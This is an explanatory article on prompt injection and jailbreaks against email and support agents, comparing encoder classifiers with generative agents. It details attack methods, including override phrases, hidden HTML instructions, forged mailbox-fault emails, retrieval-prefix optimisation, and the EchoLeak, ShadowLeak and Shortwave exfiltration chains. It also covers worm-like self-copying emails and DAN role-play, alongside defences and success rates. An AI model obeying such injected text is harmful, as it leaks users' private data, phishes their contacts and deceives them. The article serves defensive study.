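# Prompt injection and jailbreaks against email and support agents, and whether encoder classifiers resist them better

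## What email and support agents read, decide and do

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text that makes a language model depart from the task its operator or user set. It became a practical problem for ordinary companies when they connected language models to inboxes and help desks, because anyone who knows the address can write part of what the model reads.

An email agent is a language model with access to a mailbox and tools to search, draft, send or delete messages. A support agent answers customers or handles tickets, with access to customer records or to actions such as refunds. Government guidance from CSC Isle of Man lists assistants with email access and customer-facing chatbots among the exposed systems. A common proposal is to give part of the reading to an encoder classifier, a model such as BERT that returns scores for a list of labels and cannot write text or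 call tools.

The running example is an invented shop that receives 10,000 messages a day at its support address. The shop sorts them into billing, technical, cancellation and spam. An agent can then look up orders, draft replies and pay small refunds.

### The agent's loop

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) divides an email agent into three parts. The language model interprets the request and the mail and picks the next step, but it has no direct access to the mailbox. A software framework assembles the model's input, describes the available tools and carries out the tool calls that the model writes. The email service stores, sends and deletes the messages.

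At each step the model's input holds a system prompt, in which the operator sets the agent's role and its rules for using tools; the user's current request; whatever mailbox content the agent has retrieved so far, which may be none; and the list of tools. From this the model produces a mailbox operation, a plain answer or a refusal. At the shop, an email about a broken lamp might go like this:

1. The framework writes out the system prompt, a standing request to handle the next message, and descriptions of the three tools. It then adds the customer's email.
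2. The model outputs a call to the order tool, with the order number it found in the email.
3. The framework runs the call and appends the order record to the input.
4. The model runs again on the longer input and outputs a refund call with an amount. The framework pays and appends the confirmation.
5. The model calls the drafting tool for a reply. On its next run it outputs no tool call, and the loop stops.

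*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) writes the same loop as a formula. The history before step t is H_t = (T, A_1 … A_{t−1}, O_1 … O_{t−1}), where T is the user's task, the A's are the earlier actions and the O's are the observations the tools returned. The model draws its next action A_t from a distribution conditioned on H_t. An action can contain several tool calls, each with a function name and arguments, and the loop repeats as long as a call is pending.

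Because the history only grows, the email from step 1 is still in the input at step 5, and a sentence in it can take effect several calls after the agent first read it. If the order record contains a delivery note that the customer typed at checkout, step 3 adds more untrusted text, meaning any text in the model's input that an outsider could have written. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that frameworks typically put tool results back into the input without explicitly marking how far to trust them. The agent also infers the condition of the mailbox from this text, which makes forged error notices useful to an attacker.

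### Orders and data in one sequence

The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the word pieces that language models process. In chat models, reserved tokens mark the start and end of each stretch of text and assign it a role such as system, user or tool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these markers as delimiters that the model learns to parse, so any influence they have comes from training. The markers are also conventions. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that different model families use entirely different tokens for the same role. No component checks whether a sentence's role allows it to give instructions before the sentence influences the output.

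*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values to the database separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, and David C concludes that developers may never fully remove prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that someone without them can manipulate it into using.

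Training could still teach a model to respect the role markers well enough in practice. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how far it does in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of five roles and trained a linear probe (a simple classifier on the model's internal activations) to tell the roles apart. Because only the markers differed, the probe could only learn their effect on the activations. The researchers then ran the probe on the activations of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, for a short conversation about gardening. The probe gave the model's own reasoning text an average probability of being reasoning of 85% with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user markers. The text's apparent role therefore depended almost entirely on how it sounded.

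A probe shows what a model's activations contain, but does not prove that those contents drive its behaviour. Ye and colleagues also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time where the probe measured the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time where it measured the most. This makes the explanation considerably more believable, though for ordinary injections the evidence is still only correlational.

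### Injection and jailbreak

Prompt injection is direct when the person talking to the model types it, and indirect when it arrives in content that the model reads, such as an email, an attachment or an order note. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its training or its operator's rules forbid. One message can be both, because the injection terms describe who wrote the text and how it reached the model, while "jailbreak" describes whose rule the model broke. If a customer uses the shop's chat window to talk the agent into a refund above the limit, that is a direct injection because the agent left its task, and a jailbreak because it broke the operator's rule. An email that makes the agent put another customer's address into a reply is an indirect injection. Getting the support bot to write instructions for a weapon is a jailbreak mainly against the developer's training, not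 the shop's rules.

The same malicious instructions count as a direct injection if a customer types them into the chat window and an indirect one if the customer emails them to the support address, where the agent works through a queue under a standing request. Chu gives the usual ranking of whose instructions should take priority: developer, operator, user, then environment, which covers everything the tools return. The chat customer counts as a user, while the email customer counts as part of the environment. Both are strangers to the help desk, so the business may not want to give chat customers much authority despite their higher rank.

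Other writers define prompt injection and jailbreaking differently. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, complained in a post (Willison (2024)) that people keep using the term for jailbreaking. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters inside the model (both definitions are reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). Ye and colleagues use "chat jailbreak" for user messages that imitate a more privileged role, and say that jailbreaking is broader than this. A test set with "jailbreak" in its name may therefore contain little that resembles hostile email.

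He and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack. Some need a tool that the user's task does not, as when a request for a summary ends in a payment. Others use only the tools the task already requires and change the arguments. At the shop, such an attack could put a stranger's order details into a reply that the agent was going to draft anyway. Limiting the agent to the tools its task requires prevents the payment but not the altered draft.

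The defence they propose does not try to cover cases where the user has let outside content fully determine an action, for instance by telling the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list. An attacker who can edit the list then only has to add an item. Support mail is close to this case, because the shop wants the agent to act on some instructions in untrusted text, such as a customer's "please refund the lamp". A message becomes an injection when it gets the agent to do something the shop never meant to let a customer decide, such as refunding more than the limit or showing someone else's order. It is often impossible to tell from the wording alone whether a message is an injection.

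Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and each study sets its own definition of that goal. The rate also depends on how hard the attacker tried. An adaptive attack is one designed, or found by search, to beat the specific defence being tested. In the adaptive tests by He and colleagues, the attacker knows the user's task and the defence, and can watch the agent's inputs and outputs. The researchers consider such an attacker unlikely in practice and use it as a stress test.

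### What an encoder classifier computes

In most generative models, each token's internal representation can draw only on the tokens before it, because the model has to predict what comes next. In an encoder each token draws on the whole text, in both directions. BERT adds a special classification token to the input, and after the last layer that token's vector h stands for the whole message. A classification layer then multiplies h by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant, which gives one score z_i for each of K labels. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

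p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose the email about the lamp gets scores of 3.0 for billing, 1.0 for technical, 0.5 for cancellation and −1.0 for spam. These convert to probabilities of 0.81, 0.11, 0.07 and 0.01, so the program files the message under billing. The model can only score these four categories, so nothing the customer writes can make it output a refund call.

The customer's text can still change the answer from one of the four labels to another. *Ranked but Not Stopped* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a hijack as injected text changing a model's answer to the label the attacker chose. This can happen even if the model has no tools and generates no text. An attacker may not need to write anything that looks like an instruction, because an adversarial edit, a small change to characters or words, can alter a classifier's label while keeping the same meaning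 for a human reader.

The word "classifier" covers several ways of getting labels from a model. The shop could fine-tune an encoder, such as BERT or its relative DeBERTa, on its own past messages and the labels its staff gave them. The label set is then part of the model, so adding a fifth category for returns would require a new classification layer and more training.

A zero-shot natural language inference (NLI) encoder avoids the training. NLI is the task of judging whether one text entails another. Yao and colleagues tested a DeBERTa model that takes the message as the premise and pairs it with one sentence per label, stating that this label is the answer to the question. The model scores how strongly the message entails each sentence, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Four labels require four passes through the model. The premise and sentence must fit into 512 tokens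 together, so the program cuts off the end of a long message.

Typed decision models are newer. The caller sends a text, a question and a list of options, and the model returns one probability per option and no free text. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) dates the current interest to 15 September 2026, when the company TypeSafe released a commercial model called Jev, and reviews 28 papers that appeared within nine days of the release. The options are set in each request. In an example from *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026), they include a "billing" label and its definition. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that these models can handle any number of options because one shared function scores each option, whereas a conventional classification layer has separate weights for every label.

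An ordinary language model can do nearly the same job if the program reads the probabilities of its possible answer letters. *GLiDE* (2026) gives an example that could come from the shop. The prompt describes a parcel that arrived damaged and lists four options: (A) refund, (B) replace, (C) escalate, or (D) ask for more information. It ends just before the model would write its answer letter. The program then looks up how probable each letter is as the next token, which in this illustration gives 0.64 for A, 0.21 for B, 0.11 for C and 0.04 for D. Yao and colleagues read two general language models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, in this way.

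### Three properties that people run together

People who recommend an encoder against prompt injection often mean a model that has an encoder architecture, does not generate text, and was not trained to follow instructions. A BERT model fine-tuned on support tickets has all three properties, but other models can have some without the others.

| Model and use | Attention in both directions | Returns free text | Trained to follow instructions |
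|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder | yes | no | no |
| Zero-shot NLI encoder | yes | no | no |
| Typed decision model | some | no | varies |
| Language model read through an answer letter | usually not | no | yes |
| Language model running an agent | usually not | yes | yes |
| Language model before instruction training | usually not | yes | no |

The row for typed decision models is vague because the name describes an interface, which very different kinds of model can share. Among the open models that Tang and Zheng list, one uses DeBERTa, another uses ModernBERT, and several use generative models from the Qwen family. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture. *Decision 1.0* (2026) offers its models in an encoder version, which accepts up to 1,024 tokens, and a generative-style version, which accepts up to 16,384. *Decision Models* (2026) describes a model that reads the probabilities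 of option tokens, as a language model can, but lets the prompt's tokens attend in both directions. A related model can generate hidden reasoning before it returns its typed answer, so a model that "returns no text" may still have generated some.

An encoder classifier can also take instructions, which is easy to overlook. The encoder version of *Decision 1.0* receives the text to be judged, the caller's instructions and the option descriptions in one input. The instructions have to affect the answer for the classifier to do its job, and the customer's email is in the same input. Knowing that the model is an encoder tells us what it can output, but not how strongly a sentence that sounds like an instruction will change the scores.

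### Triage and screening

The shop could use an encoder for triage or for screening. In triage, the encoder labels each message, and the label determines where the message goes. In screening, the encoder is an injection detector that checks whether a text contains an injection or a jailbreak, and the language model receives only the messages that pass.

An attacker who targets triage wants a message to get the wrong label. A scammer, for example, may want spam filed as billing so that somebody opens it. The harm depends on what the label triggers. A message in the wrong queue wastes a few minutes of a clerk's time, but a cancellation label that automatically closes an account is worth attacking. Even when the encoder correctly files an email under billing, any injection in it still reaches the refund agent if that agent reads the full email. The encoder therefore keeps hostile text away from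 a language model only if no language model reads the message afterwards.

An attacker wants the detector to classify a malicious message as harmless, and a single miss delivers the whole attack to a model with a refund tool. Flagging harmless messages is also a mistake, and it costs the shop money every day. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the detector flags. If nearly all of the shop's 10,000 daily messages are harmless, a 1% rate stops about 100 of them each day. Ordinary customers also write in imperatives, so this rate needs to be measured on support mail.

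Published categories match these jobs only roughly. Tang and Zheng's "step replacement", in which a typed decision model takes over one model call in a fixed pipeline, is close to triage. Their "judge or screener" mostly checks another system's outputs, while the shop's screen has to act before the agent reads anything. Yao and colleagues measure what injected text does to the classifier doing the task, and treat detectors that inspect the incoming document as separate systems. An encoder that keeps its topic labels steady under attack may still fail to recognise an attack, and a good detector may still sort tickets badly.

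## Attacks carried by incoming email

A hostile email does harm only if the mail provider delivers it, the agent reads it, and its text changes what the agent does next. The agent can then send data out of the mailbox, delete mail, or show its user something false. Many experiments start with the hostile text already in the model's input, so their success rates don't account for emails that the provider would have blocked or the agent would never have read.

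### Past the spam filter

Spam filtering stops some of these attacks. *Vulnerability Disclosure* describes attacks that Heinzelmann and Port carried out in 2025 for the security firm ERNW on Shortwave, an email client that adds a chat assistant to a Google Mail account. Shortwave uses Google's spam classifications, so the attacks worked only from a sender whose mail Google let through. Heinzelmann and Port used their ordinary work addresses.

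The wording of an injection contains little that a spam filter can recognise. Wu and colleagues ran 120 of their attack emails through four popular spam and phishing classifiers from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and each flagged only 6 to 11 of them. Judging by their names, at least three of the four are fine-tuned relatives of BERT, but they were trained to recognise spam and phishing, which means requests for passwords and suspicious links, so the test doesn't show how an encoder trained on injections would perform. Given these results, the invented shop shouldn't expect its triage encoder's spam label to catch injections.

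### Getting the agent to read it

The shop's agent reads every message in its queue, so an attacker only has to get a message delivered. An assistant for a personal or company mailbox usually searches thousands of messages and reads only the few that match the user's question. A common method uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The system compares the question's vector with each email's vector and passes the closest-matching emails to the language model.

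In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether hostile text gets through this search. They chose 100 questions for each of 11 public document collections and planted one malicious text per question. A text counted as retrieved if it ranked in the top five results. Without special preparation, the malicious texts were never retrieved. For example, an order to ignore all other information has little in common with a question about travel expenses, and genuine documents on that topic match the question better.

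Their attack puts a short prefix in front of the malicious text, with the sole purpose of bringing it closer to the question. If q is the question, D the malicious text, x the prefix and E the embedding model, the attacker wants to maximise

f(x) = cos(E(q), E(x + D))

where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors and x + D is the prefix followed by the text. The attacker needs only the ability to send texts to the embedding model and get vectors back. The search for a ten-token prefix runs as follows:

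1. Give every token in the vocabulary the same probability at each of the ten positions.
2. Draw 5,000 prefixes at random from these probabilities and compute f for each.
3. Keep the best 20%, and count how often each token occurs at each position among them.
4. Set each token's new probability to 0.45 times the old one plus 0.55 times its frequency among the best.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until 30 rounds are complete, then use the best prefix found.

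This takes 150,000 calls to the embedding model, which cost about $0.21 per question with OpenAI's small model. On seven of the collections, prefixes of five to ten tokens brought the malicious text into the top five almost every time. The two hardest collections needed about 15 tokens to reach success rates that were typically above 80%. Collection size made no visible difference, but the attack was harder where many genuine documents already matched the question closely.

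The researchers also tested the attack on real email, using one employee's messages from the public archive of the energy company Enron. A language model wrote ten questions that this employee might ask, and the researchers planted one hostile email for each. The agents often reworded a question before searching, which made the cruder method of pasting the expected question into the email less effective. In one task, that method got the email retrieved only 56% of the time with GPT-4o as the agent's model, while the optimised prefix got it retrieved every time.

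An attacker still has to guess roughly what the user will ask and which embedding model the system uses. A prefix built for a small Qwen embedding model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's, although prefixes built on OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested. Chang and colleagues did not test two common additions, keyword matching and a second model that reranks the results, and they acknowledge that either might weaken the attack.

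They also criticise earlier studies in which the user asks about the "latest email" and the latest email happens to be the hostile one. That setup would be contrived for a research assistant, but asking about the latest email is one of the most ordinary requests for an email agent, and an attacker can send a message at any hour. The retrieval barrier protects people who ask specific questions of a large archive, but not an agent that summarises new mail or works through a queue.

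### Commands, hidden text and impersonation

The most obvious attack is an email that tells the agent to drop its current task and do something else. Wu and colleagues tested four standard templates, with 480 attempts each, on agents that could search, send and delete mail. A bare instruction succeeded in 4.58% of attempts. The success rate was 5.42% with special characters separating the instruction from the rest of the email, 7.92% with a false claim that the original task was already finished, and 8.13% with an instruction to ignore what came before. Such commands compete with the system prompt and the user's request, and they state the harmful goal openly, which can lead a safety-trained model to refuse.

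Those rates are for serious goals, such as sending private mail to a stranger. Smaller requests can get through more easily. At Shortwave, Heinzelmann and Port first tried several techniques they knew from other models, all of which failed. Then they wrote a polite sentence asking any AI assistant summarising the email to include a particular word, and it worked. The assistant only had to write the summary a little differently, not abandon it. They built all their later attacks on the same opening.

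An attacker can hide an instruction from an email's recipient by writing it in transparent letters inside a box one pixel wide in the HTML, and the model still receives it like any other sentence. Whether the model follows it may depend on how the program prepares the email. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, collected injections from public web pages and asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained them. The models followed 3.9% of the injections when they received plain text and 1.1% when they received the HTML. The researchers attribute the difference to the HTML showing that somebody hid the sentence, while plain text makes it look like the rest of the page. Part of the gap arose because 20.3% of the HTML runs ended in errors, mostly from pages too long for the model, compared with 0.7% of the plain-text runs. Still, an email agent that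 strips the formatting to save tokens also removes the evidence that the text was hidden.

In an impersonation attack, the attacker writes the email's text as if it expressed the wishes of the user or the system. One email in the Shortwave tests contained a hidden claim that the user was practising how to spot phishing and wanted the exercise to be hard. When the user asked whether the email was genuine, the assistant defended it and displayed the phishing link as an address on Shortwave's own domain. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a text's apparent role depends heavily on how it sounds.

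Impersonating the mail system also raises the success rate. Wu and colleagues had a language model write attacks, and the share that succeeded rose from 14.38% when it was given only the goal to 22.50% when it was also given the role of an email administrator.

### Forged mailbox states

Their main attack uses an email containing a fake technical report from the mail server, for instance that the mailbox is full or a message is stuck. The email then gives a rule for handling such faults and the repair that the rule requires, which is the action the attacker wants. The repair might be deletion for a full mailbox, or an emergency backup to an outside address for a synchronisation fault. The agent can treat the repair as part of serving the user's request, which it will finish once the fault is fixed.

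The attacker in this study knows the victim's email address and can send mail to it. He has no access to the victim's device, password, mail server or agent, and he cannot change the prompts. The agent's permissions limit what he can achieve. The researchers set four goals and checked each one by its visible effect:

- Theft counted as successful when a chosen private email arrived in the attacker's account.
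- Phishing succeeded when a contact received a malicious link from the victim's address.
- Deception succeeded when the agent gave the user the attacker's text as its answer.
- Pollution succeeded when the agent created at least ten junk drafts or deleted the chosen emails.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote five attack emails for each combination of four goals and six language models, using reference material on mail protocols. The researchers ran each email on agents built with four software frameworks, for a total of 480 trials. The attack succeeded in 353 of them, or 73.54%. The success rate was lowest against Claude Sonnet 4.6 (57.50%) and highest against DeepSeek-V3.2 (85.00%). Among the goals, it was highest for deceiving the user (79.17%) and lowest for sending phishing mail (67.50%).

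The forged report contributes most to the attack's success. Success fell to 23.13% without it, and to 40.42% without the rule and the repair. Two annotators read the models' visible reasoning in all 353 successful attacks. In every case, they found that the model treated the fault as real and as blocking the user's task, and chose the attacker's action as the remedy. The drop after removing the report is better evidence of its effect, because visible reasoning isn't a reliable record of what caused an action.

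The study also compares the forged reports with attacks that a program finds by search. The best of these, TAP, succeeded in 33.13% of trials. But the search ran against Vicuna-13B, a much older and weaker model, and the researchers then used the resulting emails unchanged on the six target models. The result fairly represents an attacker who gets no feedback from the target, but it doesn't measure how well a search against the actual agent would do.

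#### Defences against the forged reports

The researchers then repeated the 480 trials with each of several defences in place.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 480 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 353 | 73.54% |
| Four general prompt methods, such as warnings and markers around the email | 342 to 350 | 71.25 to 72.92% |
| A prompt rule against acting on mailbox faults reported in an email | 291 | 60.63% |
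| Three detectors built on a language model | 334 to 341 | 69.58 to 71.04% |
| AlignmentCheck, which audits the agent's reasoning and planned action | 180 | 37.50% |
| Progent, which blocks tool calls that the user's task doesn't call for | 128 | 26.67% |
| EmailStateGuard, the researchers' prototype | 0 | 0% |

When the detector designed for forged reports rated an email as high-risk, the program put a warning in front of the email and still passed it to the agent. The 69.58% in the detector row therefore measures how agents behaved after any warnings, not the share of attacks that the detector missed.

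EmailStateGuard makes two checks before the agent carries out an action that depends on the mailbox's condition. It first queries the mail server over the authenticated connection to check whether the reported fault exists. If the email says the mailbox is full but the server's storage figures show otherwise, the guard blocks the action. If the fault is real, the guard then checks whether the tool, the recipient and the extent of the action fit the user's task, because even a full mailbox doesn't justify sending its contents to an unknown address.

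Zero successes in 480 trials is a strong result against this particular attack, but the trials used 120 different emails, and nobody rewrote them to beat the guard. Wu and colleagues also don't report how many legitimate actions the guard blocked. The guard's first check works because the mail server has accurate records of the mailbox. To catch a false claim that a parcel never arrived, the shop would need a similar check against the carrier's records. For some claims, such as that a lamp arrived cracked, there is no record to check.

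#### The 63 applications

The attack hijacked all 63 real applications tested. The researchers searched GitHub and Hugging Face for email agents, found 104 candidates, and kept the 63 that they could connect to a test mailbox and that completed the task under evaluation. Most of the 63 are more than demos. Fifty have both an official public page and a history of published versions, and 41 have at least 1,000 stars on GitHub. But this search method leads to software that outsiders can install and run, so the result gives no direct evidence about closed products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

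In these tests, the researchers tried to steal a private email, sending attacks until one succeeded. They don't mention a limit on attempts. "All 63" is therefore not directly comparable to the 73.54% in the controlled trials, where each attempt counted separately. With Gmail as the mail service and each of the six models in each application, the researchers needed 696 attempts for 378 hijacks, so about 54% of attempts succeeded. Each hijack took an average of 2.40 attempts with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.41 with DeepSeek-V3.2. Allowing repeated attempts is reasonable because a real attacker can easily send several emails, but a failed attempt may also alert someone.

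The total of 870 tested combinations appears to include 63 twice, because the results for GPT-5.2 on Gmail are identical in the comparison of models and the comparison of mail services. Six applications require the user to confirm sensitive actions, yet the study counts all 63 as hijacked and doesn't explain who confirmed the sending in those six. In the controlled trials, a request for confirmation or further authorisation stopped 12 attacks.

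All the mailboxes belonged to the researchers and contained invented data, so the hijacks had no victims. The researchers notified 67 vendors, of whom 22 acknowledged the problem. The reports led to 16 entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The study doesn't name the applications because the vulnerabilities were still unfixed when it appeared.

### Data that leaves through links and images

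An agent can leak data even without a sending tool. If its answers can contain links, an injection can make it put private text into a link to the attacker's site, and anyone who opens the link sends the text to the attacker. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found, in invisible characters, into a link in its answer. The attacker received the data only if the user clicked the link. Researchers discovered the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

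#### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, registered as CVE-2025-32711, removed the click. The security company Aim Labs found it in the same product and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, relying mainly on Aim Labs' account:

1. The attacker emails an employee. Microsoft runs a classifier to catch injections, but the email reads like an ordinary request to a colleague and gets through.
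2. Later the employee asks Copilot about something at work. Copilot's search pulls the email into the input, next to internal documents.
3. Following the email, Copilot adds an image to its answer and writes the most sensitive details it has into the image's address. An output filter removes outside links in the usual notation. The attack uses a variant that gives the address on a separate line, which the filter overlooks.
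4. The chat window loads the image without asking. A browser rule allows images only from approved domains, so the address points to an approved Microsoft Teams service that fetches other web pages on request.
5. The Teams service contacts the attacker's server, and the stolen details arrive as part of the address.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the victim would have seen a broken image at most. EchoLeak is usually called "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. However, the attack didn't start until the victim asked Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email.

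*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives two severity scores for EchoLeak on the standard ten-point scale, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft said that customers did not need to do anything and that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. They still call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection "being weaponized" to take data from a production system. However, it was researchers who took the data, and the 2024 flaw had already allowed an email attack to extract data from Copilot with one click.

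The injection classifier failed first, missing an email with no suspicious wording, but several ordinary programming rules could still have stopped the leak. Heinzelmann and Port point out that neither Google's assistant nor Shortwave displays images in its answers, so data can't leak through automatically loaded images, whatever the model writes. The shop's agent has a simpler way to leak data, because it replies to the sender and even a reply without a link can contain another customer's data.

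#### Shortwave

The Shortwave attacks show what an agent's other features can add. In the basic version the user asks the assistant to summarise an email that contains instructions:

1. The assistant follows the instructions and searches the inbox for a message from Google's account service.
2. It copies that message into the address of a link.
3. It ends the summary with the link, dressed up as a discount offer from Shortwave.
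4. The user clicks, and the researchers' server receives the message.

Then the researchers used the assistant's memory, a store of notes about the user that the program adds to every conversation. An email could make the assistant save a note that the user liked to be greeted with the content of a web page the researchers controlled. From then on the assistant fetched the page at the start of each conversation, so the researchers could change the instructions by editing the page instead of sending another email. Shortwave didn't allow the assistant to open web pages while it summarised an email, but a saved note could make it open one in a later conversation. By opening web pages, the assistant could also send out stolen mail itself, without the user clicking a link.

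The last step made the attack work without the user opening the hostile email or asking about it. Shortwave has buttons for organising the inbox and for finding urgent messages. Both buttons search the inbox and pass the text of the matching emails to the model, so the hostile email only had to be among the matches.

The attacks that used web pages worked only if the user had switched on web browsing, which was off by default, and had turned off the question Shortwave asks before opening a page. Heinzelmann and Port consider both conditions very likely, but they give no figures for them or for the attacks' success rates. They warn that the same email can produce different results from one run to the next. They reported the problems on 22 July 2025 and published on 2 September. By then, Shortwave showed users exactly what a new memory contained, displayed the full address before opening a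 link, and had added a caution about hidden instructions to the system prompt. It had also restricted web browsing to paying customers, but the researchers did not retest that change.

ShadowLeak, another case from 2025, exploited ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it had access to Gmail and the web. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an email with visually hidden text that instructed the agent to find sensitive mail and visit a web address containing that information. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might have seen nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June, and the fix came in early August. This was again a demonstration, with no known campaign against real users.

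### Mass mailings and messages that copy themselves

An agent that can send mail can also pass an attack on. In the Enron tests, Chang and colleagues used a hostile email containing instructions for the agent to include a phishing link and a copy of those instructions in the mail it sent. They asked each of the ten questions five times. With their strongest prefix, GPT-4o included the link in 84% of runs and the copied instructions in 18%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini included the link in 74% and the instructions in 64%. The researchers attributed GPT-4o's lower copying rate to greater caution about openly harmful wording, since the text to be copied included a statement that it was a worm.

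These figures cover only one generation. For the attack to spread further, the next recipient's agent would also have to retrieve the copy and obey it, and a prefix built for one person's questions may not suit another person's mailbox. An agent that answers every incoming message is again the easier target, because it reads the copy without searching for it.

A simpler instruction, to mail a phishing link to every contact, succeeded in 98% of runs with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4o-mini. With the same kind of prefix, GPT-4o ran a malicious program in only 2% of runs, but that figure rose to 80% in a system of several cooperating agents. The researchers suggest this was because the agent that ran the code never saw the email, only a seemingly legitimate request from another agent. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones, though the way a request loses its origin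 as it passes between agents doesn't depend on the model's age.

### How common injections are outside the laboratory

EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the Shortwave attacks show that working products had these vulnerabilities, but not how often criminals try to exploit them. The best available count comes from the public web, where Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion URLs, about half of an October 2025 web archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches, largely by hand, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches using two other services brought the total to 15,387.

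Only 13 of these injections were meant to extract data. The largest group, 8,894, was designed to disrupt the systems that read them, for example by making a model produce random numbers. The injections also included 4,093 meant to protect personal or copyrighted text from reuse and 3,096 meant to expose visitors that were AI programs. Some injections belong to more than one group. About 87% were invisible to a human visitor, and 54 recurring templates accounted for 95% of the total.

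The count is a lower bound, because a phrase search misses injections that avoid the phrases. The choice of phrases also affects which kinds of injection the search finds. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their cases tell the model to override its task, but many of their search phrases were commands of that kind. Web pages also have different authors from hostile email. Much of what they found came from site owners who object to automated readers, a motive that hardly applies to someone emailing a stranger. The study cites a Google report that malicious injections on the web rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but that figure also excludes email.

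The shop could run a similar phrase search over its old email. The search would find crude attempts but miss any message written like EchoLeak's.

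## Attacks through support chats and tickets

In a support chat, the attacker can be the customer. Their messages don't have to get past a spam filter or match a mailbox search, and they read each reply before writing the next message. If the agent refuses, they can immediately reword the request or open a new chat.

Retrying helps, though less than simple arithmetic suggests. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, had language models play customers who wanted an airline's support agent to break the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a ticket that didn't qualify. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the forbidden action. The researchers ran 20 such tasks four times each. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the chance of at least one success among k attempts picked at random is

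pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One success in four attempts gives 25% for k = 1 and 50% for k = 2. With GPT-4o as both customer and agent, the strongest attack averaged 70% for one attempt and 85% for four. Four independent attempts at 70% would succeed at least once 99% of the time. The real figure is lower because three of the 20 tasks withstood all four attempts, so persistence pays off mainly where the agent applies a rule inconsistently.

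### Role-play and false authority

In a role-play jailbreak, the attacker asks the model to act as a character who has no rules. People devised the best-known example, "Do Anything Now" (DAN), to make chatbots write things that their developers had trained them to refuse. When a support agent refuses a refund, it is following the shop's policy rather than that training, so playing a character without safety training gives it no reason to think the shop allows the refund.

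The airline results fit this explanation. DAN succeeded in 35% of attempts, compared with 42.5% for a customer who asked for the forbidden thing without tricks. Each figure comes from 80 conversations, so the gap may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the persona helped. Commands to override the agent's instructions succeeded 47.5% of the time, the same rate as simply insisting.

Some attackers target the operator's rules more directly by posing as a supervisor, an administrator or the system itself. They often start by trying to get the system prompt or the list of tools, so they know what to ask for next. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test by the security company Tenable. The company built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents without programming, and gave it invented customer data. The agent refused to list its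 tools at first, but it listed them all when the researchers worded the request to look like the agent's own instructions.

After that they hardly needed to deceive the agent. They asked for reservations 23 to 25 and received the card details stored with each, because the lookup tool accepted any reservation number. They also told the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, and it did, because permission to edit a reservation included the price field. These are ordinary access control mistakes, but the agent let anyone exploit them with a simple written request.

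Zenity's *AgentFlayer* describes an email attack on another Copilot Studio agent, a replica of a customer-service agent that McKinsey had built and Microsoft had promoted. Any email to the agent's inbox could trigger it. One message made the replica send back a complete internal file, and another made it send back customer records from a connected Salesforce database. Microsoft issued a fix in April 2025, two months after the report. Zenity's tests suggest the fix was mainly an injection classifier. It blocked the original messages, but Zenity expects differently worded ones to get through.

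### Escalation over several turns

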